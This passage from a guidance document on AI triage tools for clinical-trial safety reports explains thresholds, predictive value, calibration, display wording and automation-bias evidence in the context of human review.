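- Has anyone tested it on reports from trials like this one, in the same languages?
- Which urgent reports did it miss in testing?
- Who answers for a missed report, and whom does a user tell about an error?

The answer to the question about missed reports should include examples as well as a percentage. CIOMS gives the example of software that removes names from reports. If it leaves in a full name after "Mr", users may lose faith in it even when its overall results are excellent, because the error looks easy to avoid. An expert might also have hesitated over "AF", which could be someone's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation. A medical monitor who sees three missed reports can judge whether she would have caught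 them, which she can't do from a sensitivity of 90% alone.

Co-design goes further than interviews because users help design the screen. For *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), researchers spent the first half of each session asking clinicians how they use charts and data to make decisions, and the second half designing a review screen with them. This order is worth copying, because people who see a prototype first tend to discuss it instead of how they work. The way the researchers introduced the AI is less suitable for a trial. They invited clinicians to think of it as a resident (a physician in training) who checks in by text message. A resident can say when they are unsure, so users who think of the AI this way may expect a triage score to come with the same warning.

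It is probably best to consult each profession separately at first. *Developing an AI-Assisted Tool That Identifies Patients With Multimorbidity and Complex Polypharmacy* gathered requirements for a medication-review tool from 21 health professionals in six focus groups and 13 patients in three more. General practitioners, pharmacists, clinical pharmacologists and psychiatrists met separately. Five further interviews filled gaps. A trial team is much smaller and may have only one statistician, so individual interviews followed by a joint meeting would serve the same purpose. The table shows what that meeting might produce for the triage tool.

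| Role | Decides | Needs to know | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site investigator | Whether the participant continues treatment | That the tool only orders the sponsor's reading | Assumes the sponsor's software would have raised an alarm |
| Safety officer | Whether to raise a report's priority | Which reports the tool cannot score, and examples of its misses | Takes a missing flag as clearance |
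| Medical monitor | Whether the drug may have caused the event | What a flag means, and that it is not evidence about cause | Reads urgency as the patient's chance of harm |
| Trial statistician | Whether the performance figures apply to this trial | The counts behind them and the source of the test reports | Treats an uncalibrated score as a probability |
| Engineer | What to change in the model | What staff do after a flag, and which misses matter most | Preserves the ranking while the scores change meaning |
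| Head of drug safety | Whether to use the tool, and at what threshold | Expected misses and false alarms per month, and who disagrees | Approves the tool on its average accuracy |

### Agreeing on the cost of a miss

Even when everyone reads the score correctly, they may want different thresholds. CIOMS advises balancing missed cases against false alarms according to how serious the consequences of each are. Somebody has to state how serious they are, because otherwise the engineer's choice of performance measure will set the balance without anyone noticing.

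The F1 score is a common measure that combines the share of urgent reports a tool finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For the triage tool, it is 0.64 at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.33 at a threshold of 0.4. An engineer who chose the threshold by F1 alone would set it at 0.8, and the tool would miss three in ten urgent reports, compared with one in ten at 0.4. As CIOMS points out, F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight. Probably nobody on a safety team considers them equally serious, but the team would have had no say in the engineer's choice.

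This proposed division of work follows the responsibilities people already have in a trial. The medical monitor states how serious it is to miss an urgent report, because she can judge what a day's delay does to a patient with liver failure. Abstract ratios are hard to think about, so the statistician might ask her how many extra reports she would read the same day to catch one more urgent one. Suppose she answers 20 and an investigator, whose patients bear the harm, answers 50. They write their answers down before any discussion, so that the more senior person does not set the figure for both. The safety lead then estimates how long a false alarm takes to review, preferably by timing some. If each takes ten minutes, anyone can convert a threshold's expected false alarms into hours of work.

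The engineer runs the model on old reports that were not used to develop it and counts the hits and false alarms at each threshold. The statistician compares these counts with how many false alarms the monitor and the investigator said they would accept to find one more urgent report. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 adds about 16 false alarms for each extra urgent report found. Both would accept that, so they do not need to resolve their difference. If lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the last urgent report but add another 40 false alarms, the investigator would accept the change and the monitor would not.

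Before anyone chooses between the two answers, the team should check whether the disagreement is about a fact. The monitor may wrongly think that a false alarm takes half an hour, and the timings would show this. If the disagreement is about how much a delayed report matters, more data will not settle it, and the head of drug safety decides and signs. The signed record should include both answers and the reason for the choice, because the sponsor pays for the reading time while participants bear the harm of a missed report. The person who signs therefore has a financial reason to prefer fewer flags. The statistician should set a date for repeating the count, since it rests on only ten urgent reports.

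A single figure for the harm of a missed event does not distinguish liver failure from a rash, so the monitor can list the most serious events and have them always go to the top of the queue, whatever their score. The agreement also covers only one use of the tool. In duplicate detection, for example, CIOMS says an organisation may flag doubtful pairs freely if a person reviews each one, but should be stricter if the software will remove them automatically. If no threshold gives both a tolerable number of misses and a number of reports that the staff can read, the team has to find more readers or do without the tool.

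## Presenting scores, alerts and uncertainty so that they are read correctly

A medical monitor who helped choose a threshold can still misread the flags it produces. The usual summary of a tool's performance makes this more likely because it gives the share of all reports the tool classifies correctly, while the monitor needs to know how often a flag is right.

### Why "90% accurate" misleads

Suppose a sponsor receives 1,000 adverse event reports, of which 20 are SUSARs and so need expedited reporting to regulators. A tool flags possible SUSARs so that the medical monitor reads them first. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 18 of the 20 SUSARs. Its specificity is also 90%, so it correctly leaves 882 of the other 980 reports unflagged and wrongly flags 98.

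| | Needs expedited reporting | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 900 of the 1,000 reports, so its vendor can truthfully call it 90% accurate. But only 18 of its 116 flags are right. This share, about 15.5%, is the positive predictive value. A monitor who hears "90% accurate" may wrongly expect nine flags in ten to be right. Accuracy is a poor measure here because true cases are so rare that software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

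The general formula, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* applies to mammograms, is:

Positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Prevalence is the share of reports that are true cases, here 0.02, so the formula gives 0.018 ÷ 0.116, or about 16%. If 100 of the 1,000 reports needed expedited reporting, half of the same tool's flags would be right, and if only 5 did, about 4% would be. When cases are rare, specificity matters most. At a prevalence of 0.02, raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the positive predictive value only to 17%, while raising the specificity to 99% would lift it to 65%.

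Even when the tool performs exactly as specified, five in six of its flags are wrong, and a monitor who notices this may decide that it is broken. The tool is still useful, because the 116 reports it flags contain 18 true cases, whereas 116 reports picked at random would contain two or three.

A published model can also be accurate without being useful. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict, before a trial starts, whether it will have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. Of the 6,318 trials in the test set, 4.9% had such a rate. The best model was 93.5% accurate but found only 28% of these trials, while labelling every trial as safe would have been 95.1% accurate. The researchers had set the threshold using the F1 score, which gives equal weight to missed trials and false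 alarms.

A test set with too few difficult true cases can also make a tool's sensitivity look better than it is, as Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*. Measuring sensitivity properly takes a lot of work. CIOMS explains that a team can estimate the positive predictive value by running the tool on a random sample and checking every flagged report, of which there are 116 in the example. To estimate sensitivity, someone must also read the 884 unflagged reports to find two missed cases. A team should therefore ask how the vendor looked for missed cases.

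### Whether counts repair the misunderstanding

The simplest fix is to replace the percentage with a count, such as "Of 116 flagged reports, 18 needed expedited reporting." The evidence for this comes from medical diagnosis. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced physicians were given the prevalence of bowel cancer and the sensitivity and false positive rate of a screening test. Their estimates of the chance of cancer after a positive result ranged from 1% to 99%, and the correct answer was about 5%. Another 24 physicians received the same facts as natural frequencies, which are counts of people that preserve the prevalence, and 16 answered correctly. The 2015 systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* found five studies in which natural frequencies led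 to more accurate estimates than probabilities did.

Larger trials found smaller benefits from changing the display. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, randomised doctors to four displays of a blood test's accuracy and analysed the answers of 874. The doctors read about a patient who had a 50% chance of having a fictitious disease before testing positive, and had to work out the probability after the test, which was 86%. Only 11.8% of those who read the sensitivity and specificity as text got it right. The share was 25.8% with a nomogram (a chart on which the reader draws a line between scales), 35.3% with a tree of natural frequencies and 39.9% with a graph that converts the probability before the test to the probability after it. The display also affected whether doctors said they would treat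 the patient, with 65% of those shown the graph saying they would, compared with 56% of those shown text alone.

Even with the best display, six in ten doctors gave the wrong answer. But all the doctors had to work it out from what they saw, and a safety tool can print the answer.

The wording of the count matters too. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problem in two formats. With natural frequencies, 36.2% calculated the positive predictive value correctly, compared with 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios, which express how much a result changes the odds. The most common mistake with natural frequencies was to give the sensitivity as the answer. A count such as "The tool flagged 18 of 20 cases" invites the same mistake because it gives the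 sensitivity. The screen should instead show how many of the tool's flags were true cases.

The students did much worse when a person had tested positive twice. Only 4.9% were right with natural frequencies and 10.6% with odds. A monitor faces a similar problem if a triage tool and a causality tool both flag one report. The textbook calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, but two tools that read the same narrative probably don't. The statistician should therefore count how often double flags were right in testing and display that figure.

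A screen can also state how often the tool is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify invented tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. Students made errors on 13% of those samples if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, on 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and on 29% if they had read neither. In their abstract, Vicente and Matute credit the emphasis on error, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The clearest result was that students warned about errors did better than those told nothing in the second half of the assisted task. In a second experiment with 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced such errors from about 30% to 17%. In a third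 experiment, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

The experiments give good reason to prefer counts and to state the error rate, but none of the participants reviewed safety reports for months. A warning that students read once, minutes before a task, may have little effect on a monitor who sees it every day.

### Calibration

A count describes all flagged reports together, so it cannot show that one is more worrying than another. A tool can show this by displaying a probability for each report, provided that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. With calibrated probabilities, about 20 of every 100 reports given a probability of 20% are true cases.

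To check this, the statistician sorts test reports into bands by stated probability. For each band, the statistician multiplies the number of reports by their average stated probability to get the expected number of cases, then compares that with the actual number. The table shows this comparison for the 1,000 reports, assuming that the tool flags those with a stated probability of 10% or more.

| Stated probability | Reports | Average stated | Cases expected | Cases observed |
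|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 884 | 0.5% | 4 | 2 |
| 10% to 34% | 80 | 20% | 16 | 6 |
| 35% to 64% | 26 | 50% | 13 | 5 |
| 65% or more | 10 | 80% | 8 | 7 |
| All | 1,000 | | 41 | 20 |

The model predicts about twice as many cases as there are. In the band where the predicted probability averages 20%, only 7.5% of reports are true cases (95% confidence interval about 3% to 16%). In the top band, 7 in 10 are true cases, but the interval is 35% to 93%, so this is little evidence of whether the predicted 80% is right. Reports with higher predicted probabilities are still more often true cases, so the bands are in the right order.

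Engineers can often correct such a model without retraining it, by fitting a curve to a separate set of old cases and using it to convert the model's outputs into better probabilities. Hêche and colleagues did this for their dosing-error model. Before the correction, only 0.8% of trials with a predicted risk of 5% to 10% had the problem. Afterwards the figure was 7.9%, and the other risk groups also matched their predicted ranges. The correction did not improve the model's ability to tell risky trials from safe ones.

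The same study shows why a team should ask for the bands as well as a summary figure such as the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. The correction reduced it from 0.090 to 0.041, but a model that gave every trial the average risk of 4.9% would score about 0.047 without distinguishing higher-risk trials from lower-risk ones.

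A model calibrated on past trials can be miscalibrated in a new one for several reasons, the simplest being a change in prevalence. If SUSARs made up 2% of the old reports and make up 0.5% of the new ones, the probabilities will be too high, even if individual SUSARs look the same. A correction like the one above can fix this once there are enough new cases.

A new drug can cause a worse failure. Suppose the model learned from arthritis drugs that mostly harmed the liver, and the new drug inflames the heart muscle. The early reports mention tiredness and breathlessness, which were usually trivial in the old trials, so the model gives them low probabilities. Rescaling the probabilities will not help, because the model ranks these reports below harmless ones. CIOMS notes that tests can miss this weakness if the test reports cover the same drugs and events as the training reports but the tool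 will be used on a wider range.

The definition of a case can also change during a trial. When the sponsor adds a reaction to its reference document for the drug, later reports of that reaction no longer count as unexpected, so they are not SUSARs. A model trained using the old document will keep giving these reports high probabilities.

Calibration sometimes carries over to later trials. In the dosing-error study, the test trials had finished later than the training trials, and the predicted ranges held reasonably well in early, middle and late phases of drug development. But all the trials came from one registry. A team with a new drug can check calibration on its own reports, although the first 300 would contain only about six SUSARs at a prevalence of 2%. Until the team has more reports, it would be safer to display flags without probabilities.

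### Deriving the threshold from the cost of errors

With calibrated probabilities, a team can calculate the threshold from how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Let C_FP be how much worse it is to flag a report that the tool should have left alone than to leave it alone, and let C_FN be how much worse it is to miss a report that the tool should have flagged than to flag it.

If a report has probability p of being a true case, flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of not flagging it is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

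Flag when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the medical monitor and the investigator from the earlier example give the same answers for this tool. The monitor would read 20 extra reports to catch one more case, so she considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and her threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. The investigator's answer of 50 gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If a report has a probability of 3%, flagging it has an expected harm of 0.97 false alarms. Leaving it has an expected harm of 0.6 false alarms by the monitor's figures and 1.5 by the investigator's, so only the investigator would flag it. A threshold of 50%, the default in much software, is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

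The formula gives the wrong threshold if the probabilities are wrong. In the calibration table, a stated probability of 20% corresponded to an actual rate of 7.5%, so a stated 5% might correspond to 2%. A team that applied the monitor's threshold to these stated probabilities would flag many reports that she doesn't think are worth reading early. Counting hits and false alarms at each threshold, as described earlier, avoids this problem because it doesn't require probabilities.

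The formula also leaves out review capacity. At ten minutes each, the 116 flagged reports take about 19 hours to read. If the monitor has only ten hours, she can read 60. Working down from the highest scores, she would read the 36 reports in the top two bands, which contain 12 cases, and 24 of the 80 in the next band, which might contain two more. She would see about 14 of the 20 cases in time instead of 18. The formula treats each report separately, so it does not include the added harm when time spent on a false alarm keeps her from reading a true case that day. A team in this position should record that staffing determined the threshold and how many cases it expects to read late because of that.

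The formula assumes that a flag leads to the right action, but the monitor may still misjudge a flagged report after reading it. It also gives every miss the same weight, however serious the event. Noren and colleagues argue that performance targets based on the consequences of errors bring a model closer to what is useful in practice. But the results depend on the monitor's answer of 20, and she might have said 30 on another day.

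### Choosing what appears on the screen

A category such as "high" is quicker to read than a score, but readers need to know what it is being compared with. In the dosing-error study, "high risk" meant a predicted risk of one to two times the average for all trials. Among late-stage trials labelled "high risk", 6.3% had the problem, below the late-stage average of 7.7%. A sponsor that ran only late-stage trials would therefore have given extra attention to trials that were safer than its average trial.

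Naming the category after the action, such as "Read today", avoids this problem, but it may also make people more likely to follow the flag. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, describes a study in which advice phrased as an instruction raised agreement with the AI more than neutral information did. This effect seems acceptable when the tool only orders a queue, because following a wrong flag wastes ten minutes, but it is a reason to avoid instructions in a causality tool.

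Many tools display the model's confidence, usually so that people check its doubtful outputs more carefully. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested this in breast cancer diagnosis, with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI's confidence was low, participants agreed with it less and took longer. When its confidence was high, their diagnostic performance fell slightly, possibly because they relied on the AI too much. The scoping review found only two studies on displaying certainty, one of which reported the same pattern and may be the same experiment. Displaying confidence may therefore prompt useful caution when the score is low, but it can do harm when the model gives a wrong answer a high score.

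Other studies measured users' opinions of such displays, which are weaker evidence. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of outlines that software had drawn on scans. When they could see the software's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and they finished about seven seconds sooner. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the outlines deserved it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence levels made users rate the AI as more accurate but did not significantly change their trust.

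A single confidence figure combines two kinds of uncertainty. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) distinguishes unavoidable randomness from gaps in what the model has learned, and explains that they call for different actions. A probability of 50% may mean that half of all similar reports were SUSARs. It may also mean that the model has never seen a drug of this class, in which case the monitor should ignore the figure and assess the report without the tool. Language models can also give a different answer when run again on the same report. CIOMS recommends treating stability as a measure of performance, and a category that changes between runs should not appear on the screen as a settled result.

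An interval such as "15%, range 10% to 23%" describes how precisely the test measured the share of correct flags. Readers who see it beside a single report can easily mistake it for a range of outcomes for the patient, so it belongs in the tool's documentation, where there is room to explain it.

For outputs with several categories, such as causality, a tool can display a set of answers instead of one, for example "possible or probable". A method called conformal prediction sizes these sets to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence that people can use such sets effectively. But a set doesn't show which of its answers is more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. The 90% is also an average over all cases, and is guaranteed only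 if new reports resemble the earlier ones. When only 2% of reports are SUSARs, a tool could reach 90% overall and still leave out the right answer for every SUSAR.

A tool can also abstain, giving no output and passing the report to a person. This is sensible for reports outside the tool's scope, but it can distort the performance figures. Suppose the tool abstains on 100 of the 1,000 reports, including 5 of the 20 SUSARs, and flags 14 of the other 15. The vendor may quote a sensitivity of 93%, although the tool flagged only 70% of all 20. The team needs both figures, and somebody has to read the 100 reports.

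If the tool abstains or works from incomplete data, the screen should show why, because the reason determines what the team does next. For example, the team can query the site about a missing laboratory result, but they need someone who reads Spanish to review a report in Spanish. Incomplete records are common. In the dosing-error study, 38% of trials had no detailed description for the model to use.

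Unflagged reports need the most careful wording. Only 2 of the 884 are SUSARs, so a safety officer who skims them will rarely miss one, but those two are a tenth of all the SUSARs. A green tick or the words "low risk" convey only the first of these facts. The table suggests wording for the main situations, though no experiment has tested it with trial teams. The wording leaves out why the tool flagged a particular report, because such explanations can themselves mislead reviewers.

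| Situation | Display to avoid | Suggested display |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | "Risk 0.82" in red | "Read today. In testing, 18 of 116 flagged reports needed expedited reporting." |
| Not flagged | "Low risk" with a green tick | "No flag. Still needs reading. In testing, the tool missed 2 of 20 cases." |
| Some data missing | A score with no comment | "Assessed without laboratory results. Check whether the site has them." |
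| Outside the tool's scope | An empty cell | "Not assessed: report in Spanish. Sort by hand." |
| Two causality categories fit | The likelier one alone | "Possible or probable. The tool cannot separate these." |

### A one-page label for the team

A queue screen has no room for confidence intervals or a description of the test reports. These can go on a model label, a single page that every user receives and can open from the screen. CIOMS compares the information users need about AI to the information supplied with a medicine, which covers approved uses, dosage, side effects and warnings. This is a good guide to what the page should contain. Just as a medicine's label lists known harms beside the benefits, a model label should include examples of missed cases.

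The label is for someone who is looking at a flag and wants to know how much weight to give it, unlike the statement of use. The statistician should fill in the figures, since the engineer and the vendor have an interest in making the tool look good. A monitor who has never used the tool should then read the label and explain what a flag means and what the absence of a flag means. The label needs rewriting if she says that a flag means "90%".

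The label below is for this section's hypothetical tool. It leaves out the tool's probabilities because they were about twice as high as they should have been in the calibration check.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Expedited-reporting flag, version 1.3 |
| Use it to | Decide which reports the medical monitor reads first |
| Do not use it to | Judge causality or expectedness, close a report, or delay one that the investigator has marked as serious |
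| What a flag means | About 3 in 20 flagged reports need expedited reporting (18 of 116 in testing, 95% confidence interval about 10% to 23%) |
| What no flag means | The report still needs reading. The tool missed 2 of 20 cases, and with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 32% |
| Score | Hidden from users. The tool flags at 0.10 or above, and this figure is not a probability |
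| Tested on | 1,000 consecutive reports in English from three completed arthritis trials, none of them used to build the tool. Two physicians read every report, flagged or not |
| Not tested on | Children, cancer trials, or drugs of a new class |
| Cannot assess | Reports in other languages, scanned letters, or reports with no narrative. The screen displays "Not assessed" and the reason |
| Examples of misses | A liver injury that the site described only as "abnormal bloods"; a severe allergic reaction that appeared only in a follow-up report |
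| Expected workload | About 116 flags per 1,000 reports, or 19 hours of reading at ten minutes each |
| Performance may change if | SUSARs become rarer or more common, the sponsor updates the reference document, or the report form changes |
| Report a problem to | The safety lead, who keeps a list of errors that any user can read |
| Figures checked by | Trial statistician, with the date and the date of the next check |

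## Estimating how often reviewers will follow a wrong output

A medical monitor can learn from a tool's label how often it is wrong, but not how often she will follow its wrong outputs. Researchers measure this by deliberately showing professionals wrong outputs and counting the errors that follow. The experiments below were in hospital medicine, mostly in image reading, and none involved trial safety staff. Their results differ widely. In one, inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the tool was wrong, while in another, intensive care physicians stopped about five in six dangerous recommendations.

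### Wrong suggestions

The mammography experiment found the largest effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

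The 79.7% is the radiologists' accuracy with the right answer on the screen, not their accuracy working alone. The experiment had no readings without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, points out. The radiologists would have rated some of the 12 mammograms wrongly anyway, but there is no way to tell how many. The comparison between experience groups is more reliable, because every group worked with the same kind of suggestions.

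A more recent trial used written cases, which are closer to safety reports. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from case descriptions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service.

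The physicians who received the planted errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If these averages cover all six cases, the loss on the three cases with planted errors was probably about twice as large, since the other three had none in either group. Training did not prevent the problem, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, there was no untrained group. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

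The effect was much smaller among radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the software, and again after seeing its verdict and stated confidence. The software was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations, once with a stated confidence of 99.3%. On those 9, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%, though Rainey and colleagues reported no statistically significant change.

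Several things may explain the small drop. The participants had committed to an answer before they saw the software's, and the software was wrong so often that they had reason to doubt it. They also had less accuracy to lose, since guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right. More than two in five did the test on a mobile phone.

### Missing alerts

When a tool misses a problem, it gives the reviewer no suggestion to question. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missed alerts as well as wrong ones. Ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with prompts from a commercial tool. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 cases that it wrongly marked as suspicious. On the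 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Their eyes also came to rest slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

False prompts did not reduce accuracy in the same way. The share of wrongly marked cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. One explanation is that an experienced reader can inspect the spot a false prompt marks and dismiss it, but has no mark to check when the tool misses a cancer. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, because everyone read the images without the tool first. Practice is unlikely to explain the fall in sensitivity, though, because it should also have helped readers find the cancers the tool missed. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser drew the same contrast between false prompts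 and missing ones.

This result is small and comes from an unusual set of images, but it concerns the error a triage tool is most likely to cause. Safety officers will spend most of their time on reports without a flag.

### Little harm and too little reliance

Physicians did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 physicians using a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor with working alarms and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI's recommendations. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous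 ones (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) if a machine were about to give the doses automatically. The abstract gives 92%, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a second opinion, on the assumption that a colleague would probably have rejected the advice.

The conditions made these errors fairly easy to catch. The dangerous doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. Eye tracking, which worked for half of them, showed they looked more at dangerous recommendations than at safe ones but did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. They seem to have recognised the dose as absurd without checking it. A suggestion of "unlikely related" beside the jaundice case would not look absurd, and the monitor would have to search the file to find the error.

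The same physicians said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because there is no agreed correct dose in sepsis. But if a safety team refused correct outputs at that rate, it would lose much of a good tool's benefit. Researchers would miss this loss if they counted only the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted.

Other studies show more directly that people can rely too little on a tool. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to nearly one mammogram in five when the correct rating was on the screen. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for the model alone. The researchers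 suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts, but did not test either explanation.

Physicians were more willing to change their minds in a study of chest pain. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient, asked four questions about the patient's care, and let them revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

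The researchers planted no errors, so the study shows that physicians will accept advice but doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. That willingness could do harm when the advice is wrong. On the first question, 62% of physicians initially chose to send the patient for a stress test within two or three days, when the right answer was the emergency department. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test too, so it could have confirmed the mistake for physicians using that later version.

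In ordinary use a tool is right more often than in these experiments, so its overall effect can be good even if its errors mislead people. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared readings of 150 women's mammograms with and without an approved tool. According to the Radiological Society of North America, the 12 radiologists were more accurate overall with the tool, and there was no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity or specificity. Averages like these don't show whether readers do worse on the few cases that the tool gets wrong.

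### What makes reviewers more likely to follow an error

Experience seems to protect more against wrong suggestions than against missing alerts. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Among the radiographers, students reported changing their minds after 32.7% of verdicts and qualified staff after 19.3%. Yet Taib and colleagues' readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still lost almost half their sensitivity on the cancers that the tool missed.

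Asking a colleague may partly make up for inexperience. In the intensive care simulation, physicians with less than five years' experience stopped 79% of dangerous recommendations and more senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the senior ones. But when the nurse, following a script, argued for a dangerous recommendation, two junior physicians who had rejected it changed their minds.

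*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than specialists do. A medical monitor may have treated arthritis for twenty years but seen few cases of drug-induced liver injury. For the jaundice report, that inexperience with liver injury probably matters more than the years spent treating arthritis.

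Liu and colleagues also report that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may be why software has helped doctors more with finding tumours and polyps than with reaching diagnoses. A doctor can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this argument, but if it is right, reviewers will follow wrong causality suggestions more often than wrong duplicate matches.

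The evidence on workload is thinner. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found more automation bias under time pressure, but none of the experiments above compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. A safety officer with forty reports to read in a day works under very different conditions from the physicians in the simulation, so the 83% is best treated as optimistic.

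Reviewers are more likely to follow a tool's error if the tool has been right before. Festor and colleagues always made the first recommendation a safe one, to establish some trust. Trust can also fall quickly. Both groups of radiographers lowered their trust rating by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study, although nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

In routine work, users may never notice that a tool performs poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis alert that was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals when outsiders tested it and found a sensitivity of 33%. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge its overall performance. Clauser also warns in an editorial that readers used to a good tool may overlook a change after a software update.

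Some of this deference has little to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

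### A formula for missed cases

A team can combine the tool's errors and the reviewer's into one estimate of how many true cases will escape both. It needs three quantities:

- s is the tool's sensitivity.
- u is the share of unflagged true cases that the reviewer catches.
- f is the share of flagged true cases that the reviewer recognises as true.

A true case can escape in two ways. Either the tool does not flag it and the reviewer misses it, or the tool flags it and the reviewer dismisses it. Adding the two probabilities gives:

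Share of true cases missed = (1 − s)(1 − u) + s(1 − f)

These inputs are illustrative. Suppose a reviewer working without a tool misses 15% of true cases. With a tool, she catches 25% of the true cases it doesn't flag (u = 0.25) and 98% of those it does (f = 0.98). If the tool's sensitivity is 90%, it flags 900 of every 1,000 true cases, and she dismisses 18 of them. She also misses 75 of the 100 unflagged cases. In total, she misses 93 cases (9.3%), fewer than the 150 she would miss without the tool.

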